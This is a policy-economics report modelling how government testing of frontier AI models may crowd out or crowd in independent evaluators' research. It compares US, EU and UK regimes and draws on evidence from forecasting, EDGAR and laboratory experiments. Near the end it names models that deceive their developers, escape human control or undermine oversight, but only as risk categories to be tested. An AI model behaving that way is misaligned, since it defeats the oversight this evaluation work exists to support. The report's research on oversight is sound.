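All three laws deal mostly with disclosure. They give state officials more information than they had, but most of it comes from the developers, and much of it is public.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union has much stronger powers on paper. Under the AI Act, the providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents. If these aren't enough to judge whether a provider is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

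The Commission can then require a provider to reduce the risk, and can restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission could not use these powers before August 2026, so evaluators have had little chance to see how it will use them.

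The EU has a formal process through which outsiders' findings can lead to regulatory action. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and the Office can respond by evaluating the model. An evaluator can't issue an alert, but it can take its evidence to the panel. Businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the Office directly. The Commission doesn't have to restrict a model in response to an alert or a complaint.

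Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their riskiest models, which adds demand for outside testing. They may skip this if a model is similarly safe to one that has already passed assessment, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. A shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the duty to use them. The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office along with the developer's own, so external testing also raises the regulator's h. Signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access for research after release, which lowers c.

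Britain is in nearly the opposite position. The UK AI Security Institute can't order a developer to do anything. But Transformer reports that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, and none that CAISI found. The institute also has more influence in its own government than CAISI has in the US government, through work with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Developers often have their own reasons to fix what the institute reports, so its findings reduce danger to some extent even though it can't require repairs.

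The institute publishes part of what it learns. For example, it reported that GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours. Published results like this belong in t, and the institute's unpublished findings belong in h.

### Placing them on the two scales

The table gives rough numbers for these descriptions, using t = 1 and c = 0.04. The estimates of μ, σ² and h are all judgements. One column shows how much precision a forecaster acquires if the authority ignores his work. The last column shows how much an evaluator acquires if he wants to reduce harm and the authority uses his findings.

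| Authority | μ | σ² | h | k, to predict the outcome | k, to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| US federal government | 0.2 | 0.16 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| US states | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 3.9 | 0.93 |
| United Kingdom | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 3.33 | 0 |
| European Union | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1 | 2.75 | 2.06 |

The federal figures reflect good access, little money and a government that usually leaves matters to the companies but occasionally acts with great force. Another reason for the high σ² is the postponement of an almost identical executive order in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The states get a low h because they do no comparable testing, and a low μ because their penalties are small and mostly apply to disclosure failures. Britain's h reflects its government testers, who are the best funded, and its μ consists almost entirely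 of developers' voluntary repairs. The European μ is the least certain because it rests on powers that are only a few months old.

On these estimates, no government comes close to making the forecaster halve his research. The European Union reduces it most, by 31%. If the Commission turned out to offset 80% of the danger it expected, he would halve his research even if the Commission learned nothing more. The American and British estimates would have to be very wrong for regulation in either country to have a large effect.

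The last column varies much more. An evaluator who wants to reduce harm buys the most information for the European Union, because it is willing to act and still has a good deal to learn. He buys none for Britain, because the institute already knows much of what he could tell it and telling it more would have little effect. This zero should not be taken literally, because the model has only one danger. In reality no institute covers every risk, and an evaluator could work on one that it had neglected. He can also inform governments other than his own. A nonprofit in California can send its evidence to Brussels, and it may keep testing because Europe might respond, even when it doubts that Washington will.

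### Source, auditor or contractor

Law can give an evaluator three roles, which affect different quantities in the model. A *source* offers findings that may prompt an authority to act. A *required auditor* works for a developer that must hire one by law. A *contractor* tests on the regulator's behalf. One organisation can hold more than one role. METR, for example, advises the European AI Office under contract and also publishes findings that any government may act on.

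The law strengthens a source by making action on its findings more likely (raising μ) or more predictable (lowering σ²). The European panel's alerts do both to some degree, because they give evidence a known route to officials with power over the model. In the American row of the table, a rule that made the government's response predictable without making it stronger would raise the harm-reducing evaluator's purchase from 0.24 units to 1. If the rule also raised μ to 0.5, the evaluator would buy 2.33 units.

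A law that requires audits changes the demand for testing by setting a minimum amount that the developer must pay for, but by itself it changes neither μ nor h. The regulator's knowledge rises only if she receives the findings, and her response becomes stronger only if she has power to act on them. For example, the Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would require frontier developers to hire auditors licensed by CAISI but, as Transformer notes, would not require developers to follow the auditors' recommendations.

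Such a duty can increase spending while narrowing what auditors look at, because the law has to define what the audit covers. If the audit must check whether a developer followed its own published framework, a thorough auditor may check every promise and never consider a danger that the framework omits. The law doesn't require the auditor to search further, and doing so would earn nothing.

More testing can leave people less well informed, as an example original to this report shows. Suppose there are two risks, only one of which the law lists, and public information about each has precision 1. Evaluators can produce four units of precision a year and divide them equally between the risks. The remaining variance is 1/3 for each risk, or 0.67 in total. A new law then requires four units of testing on the listed risk, and the fees let evaluators hire enough people to produce five units in total.

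| | Units on the listed risk | Units on the unlisted risk | Total remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| After it, with the same evaluators and a few recruits | 4 | 1 | 0.70 |
| After it, with separate auditors | 4 | 4 | 0.40 |

In the second row, testing grows by a quarter, but total uncertainty rises. The listed risk was already fairly well understood, so the extra work on it removes less uncertainty than the lost work on the other risk adds. The law would reduce total uncertainty once recruitment raised total output above about 5.1 units.

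In the last row, other firms carry out the audits and the original evaluators keep all their staff. The evaluators can leave the listed risk to the auditors and spend their four units on the unlisted one. A legal duty would then widen the range of risks that the two groups together examine. Whether a law leads to the second row or the third depends largely on how quickly new people can learn the work. The December deadline for hiring auditors is a concern for this reason, because it gave six of the world's richest companies less than a month to find auditors in a very small field, whereas Illinois allows more than a year.

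A contractor's findings belong to the regulator, so a contract raises h. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that agencies contract federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models for the classified benchmark. The agencies would still make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money.

A contract can discourage other evaluators, because it gives the regulator information that they might have supplied. If the regulator is predictable, with μ = 0.5 and h = 1, an evaluator who wants to reduce harm would buy 2.33 units of information. If a contractor supplies one more unit, the evaluator buys only 1.33, so the regulator knows exactly as much as before and has paid for information she would have received free. On the American figures in the table, the evaluator would supply only 0.24 units without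 the contract, so the same contract adds 0.76 units to what the government knows. Contracts therefore add the most information where evaluators have little reason to volunteer it.

Evaluations commissioned by an agency add less if the results stay secret, because other evaluators can't see which questions the contractor has already answered. Classified tests of hacking ability may need that secrecy. The agency could still publish the list of risks its contractors were studying without their findings, and outsiders could focus on the risks missing from it.

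## What has been measured, in economic forecasting, finance and AI evaluation

The amounts of research given so far come from formulas and illustrative prices. Nieto-Barthaburu looks to a survey of professional economists for evidence that real forecasters behave this way.

Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, studied monthly predictions of US growth and inflation that the firm Consensus Economics collected between 1991 and 2008. On average, 26 private forecasters took part. They predicted each year's figures 24 times, from two years before the year ended to one month before. The table shows their disagreement as the standard deviation across forecasters, in percentage points.

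| Months ahead | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Private data about the current state of the economy should matter most for short-range forecasts, because its effect fades. Patton and Timmermann estimate that less than a third of today's news still affects a forecast two years ahead. If forecasters held different private data, they should disagree noticeably when the year they are forecasting is nearly over, but they disagree most when it is far away. Their disagreements also last. A forecaster among the most optimistic third about growth more than a year ahead had a 66% probability of being in that third again the next year, twice what chance would produce. Patton and Timmermann conclude that forecasters disagree because they have different long-run beliefs or models of the economy, and that differences in information explain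 very little of the disagreement.

Nieto-Barthaburu argues that the theory predicts this. US public statistics are good (high t), the Federal Reserve fights inflation hard (μ near 1), and it spends heavily on its own forecasts (high h).

Good public statistics could produce the same pattern on their own. At c = 0.04, a forecaster stops buying data once t reaches 5, even if nobody intervenes. The survey covers one country with one central bank, so it can't be used to compare a strong policymaker with a weak one. Patton and Timmermann also mention that professional forecasters may see each other's current forecasts in bank newsletters. In that case their information would look alike however much each had spent on it.

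The results are weakest for inflation, the variable a central bank controls best. The statistical model fits the growth forecasts well but fails its test on the inflation forecasts, which differ more at short range than the model can explain. Its estimate of how much forecasters' private readings of inflation differ is also very imprecise, at 0.486 with a standard error of 14.264.

### What disagreement can reveal

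Disagreement is a poor measure of research in any case, as a calculation original to this report shows. Suppose that many forecasters each buy a signal of precision k, with independent errors, and predict the outcome as in Nieto-Barthaburu's model. The variance across their forecasts is

(1 − μH)² · k/(t + k)².

With t = h = 1 and c = 0.04, evaluators each buy 4 units of private information when there is no regulator, and the variance of their forecasts is 0.16. If a regulator with μ = 1 arrives and they cut their purchases to 1.5 units, the variance falls to 0.06. If they ignored the incentive to cut back and kept buying 4 units, it would fall further, to 0.04. The regulator makes the outcome depend less on the state, so forecasts of it differ less. When forecasts move closer together after policy becomes stronger, it therefore doesn't follow that anyone has done less research.

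People can also disagree because they buy different information. *Expectations with Endogenous Information Acquisition* describes a survey experiment in which participants could pay for one of several signals about future US house prices. Participants valued and used the signal they preferred, but their preferences differed. Making information cheaper did not bring their forecasts closer together.

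These problems affect most of the research comparing central banks. Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009), in *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, found considerably less disagreement about inflation and interest rates where the central bank was independent. Independence is a rough stand-in for μ, since an independent bank is freer to raise rates when inflation threatens. Adopting an inflation target should also raise μ, but *Inflation Targeting and Private Sector Forecasts*, which covers 15 countries over 20 years, reports no convincing evidence that it reduces disagreement, and the estimated effects were always small. Even a large effect in either comparison could have come from steadier inflation, with no change in forecasters' research.

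Other studies measure the effects of central bank transparency, which moves information from h to the public. Eijffinger and two co-authors (2010) found that greater transparency had a sizeable effect on disagreement among forecasters in 12 advanced economies. Lustenberger and Rossi (2020), in *Does Central Bank Transparency and Communication Affect Financial and Macroeconomic Forecasts?*, used a larger sample of countries and found only limited effects. In their data, more communication went with larger forecast errors and more disagreement. By contrast, Menno Middeldorp found in his thesis, *Central bank transparency, private information*, that interest-rate forecasts in 24 countries were more accurate where central banks were more open.

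More accurate forecasts don't imply more research either. Suppose a weak but very well-informed regulator (μ = 0.2, h = 9) publishes what she knows, with t and c as before. Leaving chance aside, the forecaster's expected squared error falls from 0.17 to 0.10, while his own purchases fall from 3.1 units to none.

Bank stress tests are closer to AI testing than interest-rate policy is. Each year the Federal Reserve uses confidential data from large banks to estimate how well they would withstand a severe recession. It publishes the results and can limit what weak banks pay their shareholders. In *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017), Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner found that the results moved share prices and trading volumes, so outsiders learned something from them. They found no evidence that publication had weakened private incentives to produce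 information about the tested banks. This is mildly encouraging for a government AI institute that publishes its results, but it is no guide to one that keeps them secret, because the stress tests informed the public as well as the regulator.

### When company filings went online

The introduction of EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's electronic filing system, allows a cleaner comparison. Before 1993, people had to visit one of three public reading rooms or pay a data firm to read a company's filings. The Commission moved companies onto EDGAR in ten groups between April 1993 and May 1996. Researchers can therefore compare companies already on EDGAR with similar ones not yet on it, which makes them less likely to mistake a general change in the stock market for an effect of EDGAR.

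EDGAR in effect raised t by making existing public information much easier to get. It is therefore a fair guide to what might happen when a law makes AI developers publish more about safety. It gives no evidence about μ, because the SEC did not offset whatever a filing revealed about a company's prospects.

*Informing the Market* (Gao and Huang, 2018) found that putting company filings online crowded in private information. More analysts followed a company afterwards, and their forecasts improved. Private investors' trades also became better predictors of later returns, mainly because of the 12% of investors in the sample who traded over the internet.

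*The Real Effects of Modern Information Technologies* (Goldstein, Yang and Zuo, 2020) examined whether managers still learned from their company's share price after the same change, and found crowding out. If traders know something that managers don't, such as how a new market is likely to develop, the price will reflect it and managers will invest more when the price rises. After EDGAR, investment followed the share price less closely. *More is Less* (Bird, Karolyi and colleagues, 2021) found a larger drop in how closely investment followed the price.

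| Measure | Change after EDGAR | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts following a company | up 0.22, from an average of 2.49 | Gao and Huang |
| Accuracy of analysts' forecasts | up by 15% of its average | Gao and Huang |
| How closely investment follows the share price | down 21% | Goldstein and colleagues |
| The same, estimated separately | down 36.9% | *More is Less* |
| Estimated probability of trading on private information | down 11% | Goldstein and colleagues |
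| Share of the company owned by institutions | down 0.72 percentage points | Goldstein and colleagues |

Both sets of results can be true. Gao and Huang measured everything that analysts and small investors knew, including what they took from the filings. Goldstein and colleagues tried to isolate what outsiders knew and managers didn't. Easier access to filings seems to have led more people to analyse them, while reducing the rewards for those who had been looking for new information. The decline that Goldstein and colleagues found was concentrated in fast-growing companies, where outsiders are most likely to have knowledge that managers lack.

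The evidence for crowding out is the less certain of the two. Nobody can observe private information directly, so Goldstein and colleagues inferred it from investment and trading. They also report that the 21% fall does not hold under some stricter statistical controls, though those controls may be too strict for the data.

For AI, the split suggests that counting evaluators could be misleading. If developers had to publish much more, more organisations might comment on system cards while fewer ran new experiments. More publication also wouldn't help all evaluators equally. Gomez, in *The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure Dissemination on Information Asymmetry among Investors*, found that EDGAR widened the gap between more and less sophisticated investors, especially where filings were long and complex, because the sophisticated investors were better able to use them.

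Research on other disclosure rules is just as divided. Aoyagi lists five studies whose results fit crowding out and four whose results suggest the opposite. Several concern Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule that stopped companies from giving important news to favoured analysts before everyone else. Gao and Huang note that it reduced analysts' informational advantage. But the rule took away an easy source of private information, so analysts could have known less even if they were just as interested in finding out. The same would be true of an AI evaluator that lost its access to a developer.

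### Experiments on buying information

Laboratory experiments let researchers observe exactly how much people pay for information. *Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information* (Middeldorp and Rosenkranz, 2011) reports an experiment in which groups of 16 to 20 participants, nearly all students at Utrecht University, traded an asset whose payout averaged 200 units and typically varied by 70. Everyone saw a free public estimate of the payout. Participants could also buy a private estimate, typically off by 40 units, for 120 units of experimental money, about 1% of the expected value of their starting assets. The public estimate was typically off by 1, 5, 10, 30 or 90 units, depending on the round.

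Participants bought less private information when the public estimate was better. Prices became less accurate only where this crowding out was strongest. Participants also bought more information than the theory predicted, apparently because they were worse than its ideal traders at inferring from prices what others knew. Ruiz-Buforn and co-authors likewise found that free public information reduced demand for costly information in a laboratory market.

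Free information does not always crowd out paid information. In an experiment by Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (*Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*), participants guessed whether a jar was red or blue. The jar held 60 balls of its own colour and 40 of the other. Participants received four randomly drawn balls for free and could buy up to five more. The researchers show that promising people free information later reduces how much they buy now only if both colours seem equally likely at the start. If one colour seems more likely, the promise increases buying. Their laboratory results broadly agreed with this.

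An example with numbers that are not theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose the jar has a 75% chance of being red. A single ball wouldn't help, because you would guess red whichever colour it was. But if you are already getting four free balls, a fifth raises your chance of guessing correctly by about 0.6 percentage points, because four blue balls out of five would change your guess to blue. If the colours were equally likely at the start, a ball would add 10 points as the first but only about 3.5 as the fifth.

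Something similar could happen with an AI regulator who will block a release only on strong evidence. If neither a government test nor an outside test would persuade her by itself, but the two together might, a promise to publish the government's result gives the outside evaluator a reason to run its test.

All of these experiments change t. The asset's payout and the jar's colour don't depend on anyone's forecast, and no policymaker intervenes. *Overreaction in Expectations with Endogenous Feedback* (Linta, 2026) comes closer to intervention. Participants predicted a fluctuating number over 45 rounds. For some of them, a one-point rise in the group's average forecast lowered the actual number by half a point, much as a central bank pushes inflation down when people expect it to rise. Linta told these participants in general terms that this would happen.

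Participants tended to give too much weight to the latest number. Those who faced the stabilising feedback did so less, particularly when the number did not tend to persist from one round to the next. Linta shows with a model that this improvement would not occur if people ignored the feedback, so they must have taken it into account. Crowding out depends on this kind of awareness, since a regulator can discourage research only if forecasters think about what she will do.

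Linta's participants received their information for free, so the experiment can't show whether they would have bought less of it. In addition, the feedback came from the forecasts themselves, whereas Nieto-Barthaburu's policymaker relies on her own signal.

Nobody seems to have run a direct test of the theory, though one would be cheap. Participants would buy a signal about a hidden number, a computer with its own signal would offset part of that number, and participants would be paid for predicting the result. With t = h = 1 and data costing 0.04 per unit, they should buy 4 units if the computer does nothing, 1.5 if it offsets its full estimate of the number, and 3 if it also uses their signal in that estimate. The experiment would show whether people respond to the incentive, but unlike evaluators, students paid a few euros have no mission, donors or reputation to protect.

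### Government and outside testing of AI since 2023

No study appears to have measured whether government testing changes how much outside evaluators invest in learning about frontier models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* comes closest, with a simulation in which six developers, an evaluator, a regulator and four kinds of funder respond to one another. The study varies only whether the evaluator publishes or withholds its test questions, and the evaluator doesn't decide how much to spend on information. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and notes that the issues it examines are hard to study with real data because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

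Government and independent testing of frontier models both grew from almost nothing between early 2023 and 2026. Britain and the United States each set up a government testing institute in that period. At the start of 2023, Apollo Research did not exist and METR was a project inside another nonprofit. By 2026 both were established evaluators and still growing.

This growth would be surprising if government testing had destroyed the incentive to investigate, but it doesn't rule out a large crowding-out effect, because other changes encouraged investigation over the same period. Models became far more capable, so mistakes about them could do more harm. Donors alarmed by that progress gave more, and governments set up institutes for the same reason.

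A calculation shows how much such growth could hide. Suppose that a forecaster buys 4 units of precision when there is no regulator, with t = 1 and c = 0.04. More powerful models then make each error nine times as costly, and a regulator with μ = h = 1 arrives at the same time. He now buys

3 × 0.5/√0.04 − 1 = 6.5 units.

The evaluator's research has grown by more than half, but he would have bought 14 units without the regulator, so she has displaced 7.5. Someone who saw only the growth might conclude that regulation had encouraged his research.

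The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If governments' demand for results had driven the growth in testing, and developers then restricted access, the resulting decline would look like crowding out even though regulation was still encouraging testing.

### A test that existing records could support

Governments have a larger information advantage over outsiders on some AI risks than on others. Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies hold secret knowledge about nuclear weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks, but nothing comparable about whether models deceive their developers or might escape human control. If a well-informed regulator discourages outside research, then once governments begin testing, outside evaluators should hold back more on weapons and cyberattacks than on deception and loss of control.

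System cards could supply the data. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* already maps each evaluation to who carried it out and who paid for it. Researchers would add the date, the developer and the type of risk, and count government evaluations separately. They could then compare the growth of outside testing in the two groups of risks before and after government testing began.

Developers also signed agreements with the US government at different times, just as companies joined EDGAR at different times. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements well before Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. Researchers can therefore check whether outside testing for cyber and biological risks slowed at each developer after its own agreement took effect. However, the date of a US agreement may not mark the start of government testing, because the British institute may have examined the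 developer's models earlier.

If outside tests per system card rose from two to three for deception and loss of control but stayed at two for cyber and biological risks, the second group would have a third fewer tests than if it had grown as fast as the first. This would be evidence for crowding out, especially if the gap opened soon after each agreement and was widest where officials were most likely to act. Equal growth in both groups would be evidence against a large effect, and faster growth in cyber and biological testing would suggest crowding in.

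A gap would not prove that evaluators had done less research in total. For example, the nonprofit with a fixed grant moved one of its two units of research on cyberattacks to loss of control. The comparison would show a shortfall of two-thirds, although the nonprofit's total research did not change. Researchers would have to report the totals as well as the difference.

The small number of evaluations is a more serious limitation. Outsiders carried out about 166 of the evaluations in the mapping. If these were split evenly between the two groups of risks and the two periods, and varied only by chance, the comparison would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall of nearly 60%. The falls roughly estimated for existing governments were much smaller, at 31% for the European Union and about 12% for the US federal government. Detecting them would take roughly 900 and 7,000 outside evaluations,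 respectively. Some of the 166 may come from government institutes and would have to be excluded.

A count measures effort poorly, so evaluators could report how many staff hours they spent on each type of risk, including work that developers chose not to cite. They could also record the access they requested but didn't get, because limits on access can hide crowding out.

Several other influences could create a gap or conceal one:

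- Secrecy makes some tests expensive or illegal for outsiders. An evaluator may avoid nuclear questions because its staff have no security clearance.
- Donors have favourites. Coefficient Giving's interest in agents that undermine human oversight would increase testing for loss of control whatever governments did.
- Capabilities don't improve evenly. A sudden advance in hacking would attract more cyber testing and could hide crowding out.
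- Governments may be readier to act on weapons and cyberattacks as well as better informed about them. The comparison would then measure the combined effect of μ and h.

Separating μ from h would require a change in one without the other, and June 2026 does not clearly provide one. That month the US government forced two models offline over a cyber finding, which might reasonably have led an evaluator to raise his estimate of μ. The president also ordered a classified cyber benchmark, which should raise h, and the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Any change in outside cyber testing that summer could be due to all three.

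An institute could produce better evidence by randomising part of its testing programme. CAISI, for example, can't test every model for every danger on its present budget. It could choose at random which of several similarly important risks to test, announce the choice before outside evaluators make their plans, and see where they put their effort. It could also choose at random which of its less sensitive findings to publish, which would show whether evaluators do more when they can see what the government has missed.
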